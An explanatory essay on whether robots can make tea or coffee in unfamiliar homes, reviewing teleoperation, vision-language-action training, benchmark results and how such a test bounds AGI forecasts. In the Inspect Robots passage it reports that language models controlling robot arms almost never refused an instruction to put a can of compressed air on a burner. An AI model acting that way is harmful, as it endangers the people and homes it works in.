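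Controlling a robot is slower when the operator is somewhere else. In October 2025, Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Neo, a humanoid home robot from the company 1X, which an employee controlled through a virtual-reality headset. Neo took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a fridge about ten feet away and about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. At 100 seconds a step, making a cup of tea in twelve steps would take 20 minutes, plus some time for the kettle to boil, which is still within a 30-minute limit.

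A successful demonstration like this shows that the hardware permits the task, but not that the hands are good, because a skilled operator can make up for bad ones. People can make tea in oven gloves by watching closely what they can't feel, moving slowly and relying on years of experience handling cups. An operator does much the same for a robot that has little or no sense of touch. A program controlling the same grippers may lack the experience that allowed the operator to use them. So Brooks could be right that humanoid robots will not learn dexterity from their current training, even if people can already cook by operating simpler robots.

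If the operator fails, the result is also ambiguous. The operator may have a poor view, a delayed connection or too little practice, and these problems might not affect a program running on the robot itself. A fair trial would give the operator only the robot's cameras and sensors, allow some practice, and report how long each step took.

### Machines that control the movements

Studies published in 2026 test the control of movement, which a person supplies in both substitutions. They connect general language models to robot arms and let the models choose the movements. Some also keep the robot the same and change only the model. With the interface in *VIA* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent succeeded 38% of the time when it ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, 73% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% on GPT-6 Astra. The arm therefore can't have caused the two earlier models' failures on those tasks. Supplying part of the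 plan, as a written list of example positions for the arm to pass through, also raised success on simulated tasks from 68% to 74% for OpenAI's agent and from 62% to 76% for Anthropic's.

*Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found similar gains on a real robot with two arms. The models had 20 attempts at each of four tasks: stacking bowls, putting something in a safe, sorting objects and capping a pen. GPT-6 Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol by 33 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5 outscored Claude Opus 5 by 24. The models still made some bad decisions that better hands would not fix. For example, when told to put a can of compressed air on a burner, no model refused more than 5% of the time.

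Handling objects now seems harder for the best models than recognising them. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), an analysis of individual actions across 12 sets of handling tasks, finds that these models identify objects reliably in varied scenes and can often recover from a failed movement, but have more trouble grasping objects and lining them up.

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much weak planning and weak handling each contribute to failure, although only in simulation. When GPT-6 Astra had only the robot's sensors and, in most tasks, a single attempt, it solved 34% of 456 hard tasks. For 391 of them, the researchers also let it read everything in the simulator, restart freely and submit a recorded movement, which they replayed on the same simulated robot. It then solved 77%. On 191 of these tasks, Astra succeeded with the extra access and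 failed without it, so the simulated body could do the task and the failure had another cause.

To find out what, they went back to the ordinary setup and added two of the advantages separately.

| What GPT-6 Astra had | Success on the 391 tasks |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited restarts | 53% |
| All of these | 68% |

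The effect depended on the kind of step. Wang and colleagues call a step coarse if, for example, an object only has to end up inside a container, and precise if it needs a tight fit or an exact position. By that definition, dropping a tea bag into a cup is coarse, and setting a kettle on its electric base is precise. Of the tasks Astra had failed at a coarse step, it solved 14% on a plain second attempt and 34% when it had exact information about the objects. At precise steps, the same information made almost no difference (21% against 19%), but restarts raised the figure to 36%.

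Astra often failed at precise steps even when it had the exact position of every object. This is the best evidence that handling, meaning accurate control of movement, is a separate problem from seeing and planning. Restarts let the model find the right movement by trial and error, but they would be much less useful in a real kitchen, where a robot can't return to a saved state after a spill. The simulation also doesn't measure how much harder real liquids and worn grippers would make the task.

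Speed is a further problem. Wang and colleagues ran 54 simulated tasks both with and without pausing the world while Astra reasoned. Astra solved 23 with the pause and 17 without it. Real robots controlled by these models have the same problem. *RoboColosseum* (2026) notes that every decision requires a round trip to the model provider's servers, so the models act much less often than vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. The delay would leave a robot too slow to steady a tipping mug, though it could still wait for the model to decide which cupboard to open.

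## What robots have done in homes and kitchens

Many of the robots that companies now demonstrate in kitchens run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which react quickly but are much worse than general language models at working out what needs doing. By late 2026, such robots had made espresso on a machine they had practised with and cleared away dishes in kitchens they had never seen. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which a robot made a drink in an unfamiliar home.

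### How engineers train a household robot

Engineers who want a robot to drop a tea bag into a cup usually start with a neural network already trained on a huge number of pictures and texts. Benjie Holson, a roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, says that such a network already understands what a teapot is and that someone might want to fill it. Training on the task therefore doesn't have to start with basic geometry.

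The engineers then train the network to turn camera images into movements, using recordings of robots doing many different tasks. Most of these recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot. The operator may wear a virtual-reality headset, and the robot's hands copy the operator's while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint.

Finally, operators record the tea bag task itself, perhaps hundreds of times, and the engineers continue training the network on those recordings, which is called fine-tuning. The network learns to predict what the operator did next from the images and joint positions at each moment. *Being-0* (Yuan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid robot that learned its manual skills in much the same way, though without the earlier stages. Each skill took 50 to 150 recordings, or less than an hour of an operator's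 time. The robot's network plans one second of movement at a time, in ten steps, before it processes new images.

Teleoperation is slow and requires bringing a robot to every home where a company wants recordings. Sunday Robotics, which makes a wheeled home robot called Memo, instead has people wear a $400 glove while they do their own chores. Yanko Design's *Memo home robot brews espresso and loads the dishwasher on its own* reports that the company has collected data this way from more than 500 households. That is about a tenth of the 5,000 homes in the imaginary tea company's plan, so the plan no longer looks far-fetched.

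However, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) points out that a robot that only imitates people is limited by the quality of their demonstrations, and that operators can be very slow. Reinforcement learning lets the robot learn from its own attempts as well. An early system, QT-Opt, learned to grasp objects from more than 580,000 real grasps.

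Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, starts from a trained VLA instead. In its method, which *π*0.6* (2025) calls RECAP, the robot attempts the task by itself and a person takes over to correct some of its mistakes. A second network estimates, at each moment, how much longer the task will take. Comparing these estimates shows whether a movement helped:

gain = time expected before − time the movement took − time expected after

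Suppose the network predicts that the task will take another 60 seconds. The robot spends 5 seconds picking up a cup, and the prediction falls to 50, so the movement saved 5 seconds. If the robot had knocked the cup over in that time and the prediction had risen to 80, the movement would have lost 25 seconds. The VLA trains on both good and bad movements, each labeled to show whether it did better than expected. When the engineers deploy the robot, they set the label to "better".

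### Coffee in places the robot knew

The best-known coffee robot from a university uses the language model GPT-4 rather than a VLA. The University of Edinburgh says that its robotic arm can prepare coffee in a busy kitchen, searching for a mug and working out how to open unfamiliar drawers. *Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks* (Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which someone told the arm that they were tired and had friends coming for cake, and asked for a hot drink and a plate decorated with a random animal. GPT-4 chose coffee, divided the job into steps and wrote a program for each, adapting examples of pouring, scooping and opening doors that the researchers had supplied. The arm made the coffee and drew an animal on the plate. It used a force sensor to estimate how much water it had poured from the change in the kettle's weight,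 to within about 5 grams per 100 when pouring slowly.

The demonstration was less like Hall's test than the university's announcement suggests. Mon-Williams and colleagues describe the setting as "reasonably constrained", and they had told the system in advance how to handle the kettle, the spoon and the door handle. The software also kept the gripper within a space 1.1 metres long, 0.6 wide and 1 high, which is roughly what a seated person can reach. The camera system identified the white cup every time in the experiment's conditions, but only about 20% of the time when 80% to 90% of the cup was hidden. The robot also struggled to switch tasks midway unless somebody had programmed the switch, so it might have had trouble if a user asked for coffee and then decided on tea.

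Mon-Williams and colleagues report that the robot completed the task in "one shot", but give no success rate over repeated attempts. The result is good evidence that a language model can plan and program the making of a cup of coffee, but we can infer very little from it about how often the robot would succeed.

Yuan and colleagues tested a humanoid that also had to walk. It worked in an office 20 metres square, with cubicles, corridors and a coffee machine. It had learned from demonstrations how to use a coffee machine. GPT-4o, a language model, made the plans, and a smaller model on the robot turned them into directions for walking and handling objects.

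| Task | Completion rate with both models | With GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 90% | 90% |
| Prepare coffee | 75% | 0% |
| Deliver coffee | 87% | 33% |

GPT-4o's estimates of direction and distance were often wrong, and without the smaller model the robot failed to reach a table in all five attempts. Even when it got there, it might stop too far from the cup or with the cup behind its hand. When it had to put a cup on the coffee machine, it failed all five times if it simply walked up, but succeeded three times out of five if it also adjusted where it stood. A robot can therefore have a good plan and good hands and still fail because it is standing in the wrong place, a problem that experiments with an arm fixed to a counter can't reveal.

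Physical Intelligence's espresso robot probably had the hardest machine to operate, a professional one. It had practised on that machine using a method called RECAP. The company says RECAP more than doubled the work rate and roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. Halving the failure rate at each step matters a good deal in a long task. If a robot making tea in twelve steps cut its failures from 5% to 2.5% a step, it would succeed 74% of the time instead of 54%.

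Memo has also made espresso. TechSpot describes the robot using two arms that end in simple pincers to make it in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. The robot's maker planned to lend it to fifty households for a trial, which would be much more informative than making espresso in one kitchen.

### Homes the robot had never seen

Physical Intelligence has also tested a robot in homes that were not in its training data. *π0.5* (2025) describes trials in three real kitchens and three real bedrooms, where the robot had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket. A person gave it a short command such as "place the dishes in the sink", and the model generated the steps, such as picking up a cup. The company says the robot succeeded consistently on a variety of tasks in each home.

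Of these trials, this one came closest to what makes Hall's test hard, because the engineers couldn't rehearse in the rooms. The model had learned household work from recordings made in about 100 other homes, which suggests that a company may need far fewer than 5,000 homes to teach simple chores. But the chores left a lot of room for error, since an object only had to end up inside something, whereas a robot making tea has to pour boiling water into a cup without spilling it. Six rooms are also too few to establish a high success rate, even if the robot never failed in them.

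The company's robots have since worked for paying customers. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), one handled laundry at Sea Breeze Cleaners and ran autonomously 92% of the time, while another packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. These long stretches of real work are better evidence of reliability than a video.

The 92% figure is the share of time spent operating autonomously, not a success rate. People presumably had to step in during the rest, and one customer quoted by Physical Intelligence mentions a "remote intervention team". That is a sensible way to run a laundry, but a robot that needed as much help with a 20-minute cup of tea would be under human control for more than a minute and a half, and would fail any version of the tea test that forbids teleoperation.

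### Holson's fifteen challenges

In September 2025, Holson posted fifteen household challenges called the Humanoid Olympic Games and demonstrated them himself. There are five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. He looked for tasks that robots couldn't yet do but soon might, and picked several that he thought would require a sense of touch. He expected it to take a year or a year and a half for robots to do the hardest ones.

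Physical Intelligence had done most of the tasks by 22 December. Its engineers fine-tuned the company's latest vision-language-action model on each task, using less than nine hours of recordings for most of them.

| Event | Hardest task completed | What happened with the gold task |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Gold: go through a self-closing door | Completed |
| Laundry | Silver: turn a sock inside out | The gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve |
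| Tools | Gold: use a key | Completed, though the robot picked the key up from a table instead of taking it from a person |
| Fingertips | Silver: use a dog poop bag | The robot peeled an orange, but only with a metal tool |
| Wet objects | Gold: wash a greasy pan | Completed |

Scientific American reports that eleven of the fifteen challenges were completed. That figure seems to include the orange task, which Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) doesn't count as a success because using the tool was technically against the rules. Without it, the company's account describes ten successes, which is still remarkable for three months' work on tasks that somebody else chose.

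The robots were much less reliable than the videos suggest, as the company acknowledges. On average, they succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. The company didn't publish the number of attempts. If failures were independent, a robot with a 52% chance of success at each of three tasks would complete all three about 14% of the time.

The robots had no force sensors, which particularly surprised Holson because he had assumed that to turn a key or spread peanut butter, a robot would need to feel how hard it was pressing. Instead, a camera near the fingers shows the rubber bending and the knife pushing down into the bread, and the network learns to judge the force from those images. This suggests that robots can do some delicate work without a good sense of touch, though a kettle might be harder, since it looks much the same full or empty.

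In these challenges, what the VLA had learned from other physical tasks evidently carried over to new ones, which would not happen with a purely narrow system. When Physical Intelligence tried the same fine-tuning on a model that had learned from images and text but not from robots, that model never succeeded at any of the tasks and got only 9% of the way through them on average. Engineers still had to train the VLA separately for each challenge, though, so the method, like AlphaZero's, is more general than the systems it produces.

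Physical Intelligence attributes Moravec's paradox to a shortage of data on physical skills. People don't post instructions for how to move an arm while washing a pan, because everyone already knows how and can't put it into words. The model without robot training failed, which fits that explanation well but doesn't show that more recordings would make the robots reliable.

Other companies have taken up the challenges. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports a Chinese firm's claim that its robots peeled oranges, unlocked doors and turned socks inside out, up to 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's and with 30% less training data. The firm appears to have measured these figures itself.

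### Tests of other people's robots

In all the trials so far, the people who reported the result had also built the system. They chose the setting and usually the task, and they decided which attempts to show. Even if the results are accurate, they probably show the robots at their best.

In *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested other teams' models. They measured a room in a real home, rebuilt it in simulation and changed the floor plan and furniture to produce 50 layouts. The simulated robot had two arms and a wheeled base. Each model had 30 attempts at each task, with the lighting, clutter and starting positions varied. Models received partial credit for progress, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that a model finished 40% of its tasks.

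One task is to make a cup of coffee. The robot has to put a cup under the spout, pour beans into the machine, put the bag back upright, start the machine, stop it and pick up the cup. This includes much of the handling that Hall's test requires, but the machine, the cup and the beans are already on the counter. The coffee score isn't published separately from those for the other 25 handling tasks.

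The four open-ended scenarios come closer to Hall's idea, because the robot has to find out what needs doing. In one, it must prepare dinner for somebody named Ryan without being given a list of steps. According to notes about the household, he usually has a warm beef dish with a fork and knife and a fresh coffee.

| System | Handling | Finding the objects that need attention | Open-ended scenarios |
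|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.1% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Xiaomi Robotics-1 | 18.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 11.3% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing programs | 32.4% | 35.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with InternVLA-A1.5 to call on | 42.5% | 37.2% | 15.4% |

The first three are VLAs working alone, and they barely began the tasks in the open-ended scenarios, where InternVLA spent 88% of its time making no progress. Holson told Scientific American that ordering the steps for making tea is easy and the challenge is picking up the teapot and filling it. Ordering the steps does seem easy for a general language model, but a robot needs some component that can do it, and these VLAs couldn't.

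The language models, by contrast, often made suitable plans but then got stuck repeating one movement until time ran out. Mao and colleagues attributed 82% of the problems to movements that the robot couldn't make or didn't complete, and only 15% to errors in the programs or in their calls to the robot's functions. In simulation, too, Astra often fails at precise movements even when it has the locations of all the objects.

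Combining the two kinds of model worked best. For example, Astra would move the gripper close to an object, and InternVLA would then grasp it. InternVLA also handled disturbances better than Astra, such as a person moving the coffee machine while the robot was pouring beans into it. With such disturbances, InternVLA scored 44%, Astra alone scored 27%, and the two together scored 51%.

Astra also improved with practice. Over ten rounds in which it could rewrite its own control programs and keep the improvements, its average across the main tests rose from 31% to 42%. Its score on the open-ended scenarios rose only from 8.4% to 10.8%.

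Results from a simulated kitchen may not hold in a real one, so the researchers repeated some of the tasks with a physical robot in the real home, again with 30 attempts at each. Astra's handling score fell from 35.8% to 33.0%, and its open-ended score from 8.7% to 6.0%. The simulation seems to have been somewhat too easy, but not enough to change the overall conclusion.

π0.5 scored 13% on handling here, although Physical Intelligence, which made it, had reported consistent success in homes outside its training data. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. The company tested three simple chores on a robot the model had been trained on extensively, while Mao and colleagues tested 26 tasks, many of them harder, on a different robot. Mao and colleagues also had to fine-tune the model themselves, which the company might have done better. Still, a householder would care about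 the wider set of tasks, and anyone judging the model from the company's trials alone would have expected a much higher score.

The BEHAVIOR challenge is another useful check, because competing teams attempt the same tasks and the organisers score the results. The 2025 competition had 50 long household tasks in simulation, and the winning entry, built on π0.5, earned about 26% of the available credit. Entrants knew the tasks in advance and had demonstrations of each one, so this too was easier than working in a stranger's house.

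### The results against Hall's protocol

The table compares the trials with the main elements of Hall's test. "NR" means that the main account of the trial doesn't report it.

| Trial | Unseen home | Finding the kitchen | Finding the supplies | Unfamiliar equipment | Talking to the householder | No help | Repeated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh arm, coffee | No | No | Mug only | Drawers only | One spoken request | NR | NR |
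| Being-0 humanoid, coffee | No, an office | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | 75–90% completion |
| π0.5, tidying | Yes | NR | No drink to make | Partly | One command | Yes | Yes, on simple chores |
| Physical Intelligence, espresso | NR | NR | NR | No | NR | Corrections in training | Yes |
| Memo, espresso | NR | NR | NR | NR | NR | Yes | NR |
| Physical Intelligence, Holson's challenges | NR | NR | NR | No | No | Yes | 52% on average |
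| RobotAgentBench, coffee | Simulated layouts | No | No | No | No | Yes | 30 attempts; score NR |

One robot has worked in homes it hadn't seen before and others have made drinks, but none is known to have made a drink in an unseen home. The conversation with the householder is the most neglected part of the test, though it may be among the easier parts to add because language models are good at talking.

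A more serious gap is that most of these robots had trained on the machine they used, or on recordings of one like it, while a robot taking Hall's test might never have seen the householder's machine. Nobody seems to have tried one of the espresso robots in ten kitchens with ten different coffee-makers and published the results, though this would be simple to do.

No team appears to have claimed a pass of Hall's full test by December 2026. In *The robot coffee test*, a July blog post for investors, Gunz (2026) says robots have yet to pass even a shorter version, which requires a robot to make coffee without mistakes in three unfamiliar places as complex as an ordinary home. Companies are keen to publicise robots that can make one espresso, so a successful trial in three strangers' homes would probably have attracted attention.

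### What remains

Holson thinks the biggest remaining problems are reliability and safety. He called Physical Intelligence's results incredibly impressive, but warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He compared home robots with Waymo's driverless cars, which were on the roads in 2009, although he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024. Much of the work of turning what a good video shows into a product goes into fixing failures that the video didn't include.

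Safety depends partly on the robot's shape. A humanoid has to swing a leg forward very fast to stop itself falling, and it falls if it loses power, which is especially dangerous when it is carrying a full kettle. Holson prefers what he calls centaur robots, which have arms and a head on a wheeled base. They are safer, but they can't climb stairs to reach someone on another floor.

Engineers can also limit a robot's speed and force. The Edinburgh arm moved at no more than 5 centimetres a second and pressed with no more than 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, and a mistake by the language model couldn't override these limits. At that speed, carrying a cup one metre takes at least 20 seconds. Yuan and colleagues say that for now people should test robots like theirs only in controlled environments, which excludes tests in a stranger's kitchen.

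Robots need more data to work reliably in new places. Holson says that each step towards generalization seems to need about ten times as much, turning days of collection into weeks or months. If nine hours of recordings taught a robot to make tea in one kitchen, it might need 90 hours to work with different lighting and worktops, 900 for other people's kitchens, and 9,000 for unfamiliar kettles and cupboards. These steps are only an illustration, because Holson didn't define them. One operator working 40 hours a week would need more than four years to record 9,000 hours, but fifty operators could do it in about a month, which a large company could easily afford.

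Some companies already have more data than this. Xiaomi trained Robotics-1 on over 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. In Mao and colleagues' tests, it handled objects better than any other model working alone, but it scored only 18%. This suggests that a company could collect a great deal of data and still have a robot that most people wouldn't trust with a kettle. It doesn't show that 9,000 hours of tea-making would be too few, because Xiaomi's recordings covered many tasks besides making drinks.

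## How a household test can bound a forecast

Forecasters who cite the tea test usually argue that any machine as capable as a person could make tea in a house it had never seen. They add that no robot can do that yet or looks likely to for some time, and conclude that human-level AI must be some time away too. The reasoning is valid, but whether the first premise is true depends on what "as capable as a person" covers, and nobody has run some of the trials needed to support the second.

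### Ceilings and floors

Let *H* be the date when the first human-level system exists, and *C* the date when the first system able to pass the tea test exists. Suppose the test is a necessary condition, meaning that every human-level system could pass it. Then the first human-level system could pass on the day its makers finished it, so *C* can't be later than *H*. Every future in which the threshold arrives by some date *t* is also a future in which a system able to pass exists by *t*. It follows that

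P(threshold by *t*) ≤ P(system able to pass by *t*).

A forecaster who gives such a robot a 40% chance of existing by 2035 therefore can't consistently give human-level AI more than 40% by then. To give human-level AI 60%, the forecaster would have to raise the robot estimate to at least 60% or stop claiming that the test is necessary. The inequality doesn't show which change to make.

Now suppose that the test is a sufficient condition, meaning that only a human-level system could pass it. Whatever passes first is then human-level, so *H* can't be later than *C*, and the inequality reverses:

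P(threshold by *t*) ≥ P(system able to pass by *t*).

The same 40% is now the lowest figure the forecaster can give for human-level AI.

Writers who mention the test often choose one reading without defending it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* treats it as a sufficient condition, so AGI will have arrived once a machine can do the task. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) are more cautious in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a scale of levels for AGI. They discuss five tasks suggested by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which they call a variant of Wozniak's coffee test. They write that failing some of the five may show that a system isn't AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing them all would show that it is. On that reading, the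 tasks can give a forecaster an upper bound on the probability of AGI by a given date, but not a lower bound.

There is good reason to doubt the floor. A company that trained a robot on tea-making in 5,000 homes might pass with a machine that could do little else. The forecaster can allow for this by subtracting the chance of such a specialist:

P(threshold by *t*) ≥ P(pass by *t*) − P(pass by *t* and no threshold by *t*).

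If 25 of the 40 percentage points belong to futures in which only a specialist has passed, the floor falls from 40% to 15%.

### A threshold without a pass

The ceiling is the chance that a robot *could* pass the test, but a forecasting question normally depends on whether one *has* passed. A robot might have the ability for years before anyone tests it properly. The chance of a recorded pass by 2035 is therefore at most the chance that an able robot exists by then, and may be well below it. A forecaster who uses the chance of a recorded pass as the ceiling will set it too low.

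To correct this, divide the futures in which the threshold arrives by *t* into those with a recorded pass by *t* and those without one. The futures with both can't be more probable than a pass alone, so

P(threshold by *t*) ≤ P(pass by *t*) + P(threshold by *t* and no pass by *t*).

This holds whether or not the test is necessary. If a pass by 2035 has a 40% chance and a threshold without a pass has a 10% chance, the ceiling is 50%. Here is one set of beliefs that fits those figures, along with the 25% for specialists:

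| By 2035 | Threshold reached | Threshold not reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pass | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| No recorded pass | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| Total | 25% | 75% | 100% |

This forecaster gives human-level AI a 25% chance, which is half the ceiling. The ceiling rules out forecasts above it, but it is no reason to choose the highest forecast it allows.

The 10% is the hardest figure to estimate, and needing it can seem circular because it is part of the answer. It may help to imagine that 2035 has ended without a recorded pass and ask how likely it is that human-level AI exists anyway. In the table, that probability is 10 out of 60, or one in six. Someone who thinks it is one in two would enter 30% instead of 10%, which raises the ceiling to 70%, and few forecasts would exceed that. So the tea test restricts a forecast only for people who think human-level AI would be unlikely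 if no robot had passed.

### When nobody has run the test

AI could reach the threshold without a recorded pass, just because nobody had run the test. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes forecasters raising this concern in a 2022 tournament. For one question, they had to predict when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. One team pointed out that probably nobody would aim for exactly those four abilities, so they might appear together only as a by-product of a much better system. Its makers might not think it a priority to prove that it could win an old video game. Another team noted that the question might never resolve if researchers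 moved on to a different game.

A third team raised the possibility that AGI could change the world so radically, perhaps by causing human extinction, that nobody could hold the tests. A forecast that no machine would pass the tea test would then be correct even though AGI had arrived.

It matters, then, how likely somebody would have been to run the test. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that a robot able to pass exists somewhere today, and then learns that nobody has reported a pass. If the makers of an able robot would have had a 60% chance of running a proper trial and publishing it by now, the 20% should fall to

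0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 9%.

If they would have had only a 10% chance, it should fall to about 18%, so the news hardly matters.

The right figure for 2026 is hard to judge. Robot companies like publicity, and a pass in a stranger's house would bring plenty of it. But a proper trial means having a robot carry boiling water through strangers' homes, and no well-known prize rewards doing it. A robot that could pass in most homes would probably have left some trace, such as a film of one visit, but a full trial is much less certain.

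The outcome of Holson's household challenges also suggests caution about inferring that an ability is years away because no robot has yet shown it. When he posted the challenges, no robot had turned a sock inside out to his rules, but Physical Intelligence's robot did so within months.

Some surveys avoid the problem by asking about feasibility. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year, and AI Impacts told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to. By that standard, most of Holson's challenges were already feasible on the day he posted them. A forecaster who applies the same standard to the tea test needs to know what a well-funded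 team could do in a year, which is harder to observe than a recorded pass.

### Passes and failures as evidence

A bound is useful only if passing the test is at least roughly necessary or sufficient for human-level AI. If it is neither, a result can still be evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular robot, including the model that controls it, is human-level. Suppose also that 90% of human-level systems would pass the tea test, and so would 30% of other systems, because some of them are well trained for narrow tasks like this one.

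Of 100 such robots, 20 would be human-level, and 18 of those would pass. Another 24 would pass from the remaining 80. Of the 42 robots that pass, 18 are human-level, so a pass raises the chance that a robot is human-level from 20% to 43%. Only two of the 58 that fail are human-level, so a failure lowers the chance to about 3%.

These results would give a forecaster good reason to care about the test, mostly because a failure is informative. But they hold only if nearly every human-level system has a body good enough for the job. If human-level systems may lack good hands, perhaps only 40% of them would pass, which means 8 of the 20 pass and 12 fail. A pass then raises the chance only to 25% (8 out of 32) and a failure lowers it only to 18% (12 out of 68), so the forecaster would learn almost nothing either way.

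Better examiners can change the other assumption, the pass rate for specialists. Random addresses, private surprises and a ban on remote help would make many specialists fail, and might cut that rate from 30% to 10%.

| Human-level systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Chance after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 40% | 30% | 25% | 18% |
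| 40% | 10% | 50% | 14% |

The stricter protocol makes a pass much stronger evidence of human-level ability but hardly changes what a failure means. That depends mainly on what proportion of human-level systems would pass, which an examiner can't raise by choosing houses more carefully. The bounds are the extreme cases in which one result is conclusive. A single failure rules out human-level ability if all human-level systems pass, and a single pass establishes it if no other system passes.

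If three robots run on the same model and have the same grippers, they will probably fail for the same reason, so the second and third failures add little evidence. Applying the full update for each failure would therefore be a mistake. With the 90% and 30% figures, each update divides the odds by seven, so three in a row would reduce a 20% chance to below one in a thousand. The cause of a failure also matters, because a robot that can't work out which cupboard to open gives better evidence against human-level intelligence than one that opens the right cupboard and drops the cup.

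### Which thresholds include physical work

How many human-level systems would pass depends heavily on what "human-level" means, and forecasters use the same words for very different things.

AI Impacts' survey defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It excludes only tasks for which being human is an inherent advantage, such as serving on a jury. People are paid to make coffee in customers' houses, so machines would have to pass the tea test to reach this threshold. Passing would be far from sufficient, because machines would also have to do all the other tasks better and more cheaply than people.

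It is less clear whether the people answering the survey read it that way. The survey also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable. By the definitions, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, yet the answers for occupations were about seventy years later than those for tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but mention the possibility that people think of physical manipulation when asked about occupations and not when asked about tasks. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest round of the survey, reports a gap of 56 years, which is still unexplained.

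If that explanation is right, many respondents were forecasting desk work, and robots' trouble with kettles would barely limit their answers. The survey's design gives the explanation some support. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and the first three do a good deal of physical work. But respondents also had to name a job likely to be among the last to be automated, and the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. If they had expected the delay to come mainly from robots, they would presumably have named physical jobs, such as plumbing, more often. Physical work may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

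Other definitions deliberately leave out physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) sets its threshold at a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The definition covers office assistants but excludes their physical tasks, such as making tea for visitors, so a system with no arms could meet it in full.

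*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score, and excludes motor skills and touch in order to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Marcus, a co-author, had said three years earlier that an AGI should be able to cook in any kitchen. The two positions need not conflict, since someone can think cooking is a good test and still sign a definition that doesn't require it. But a forecaster who cites Marcus for the kitchen test should check which threshold the forecast uses.

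Google DeepMind's position has become harder to summarise. In 2023, Morris and colleagues held that physical ability makes a system more general but "should not be considered a necessary prerequisite" for AGI. Their Competent AGI level requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. In March 2026 the company published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which lists ten mental faculties in which a system should match people. One of these, generation, includes producing text and speech, but also motor control of "a body or robotic actuators". Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) write that a system lagging behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence.

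Taken strictly, that could make the tea test matter again, but whether it does depends on how examiners combine the scores, which Burnell and colleagues leave open. Generation has four parts (text, audio, actions and thoughts), and actions have three (motor control, computer control and tool use). If each part counts equally, motor control is one-twelfth of the generation score, and a system without it could still beat the median person by writing very well. Burnell and colleagues also treat carrying out an action as partly separable from deciding what to do, so a robot that reaches for the right cup and knocks it over would lose marks for generation but not necessarily for planning.

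The automated coder, a milestone that some forecasters use, is the narrowest of these thresholds. It is a system able to take over all the programming at a leading AI company. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains that forecasters care about such abilities because AI that does most of the work of AI research and development could greatly shorten the time to later advances. An automated coder works entirely on a computer, so the tea test has no direct bearing on when one will exist.

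| Threshold | What the machine must match | Would clumsy hands rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Human workers at every task, for less money | Yes |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Top professionals at non-physical tasks | No |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | The median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | No |
| AGI in ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Adults in every faculty, including generation | Depends on the scoring |
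| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult's cognition | No |
| Automated coder | Programmers at an AI company | No |

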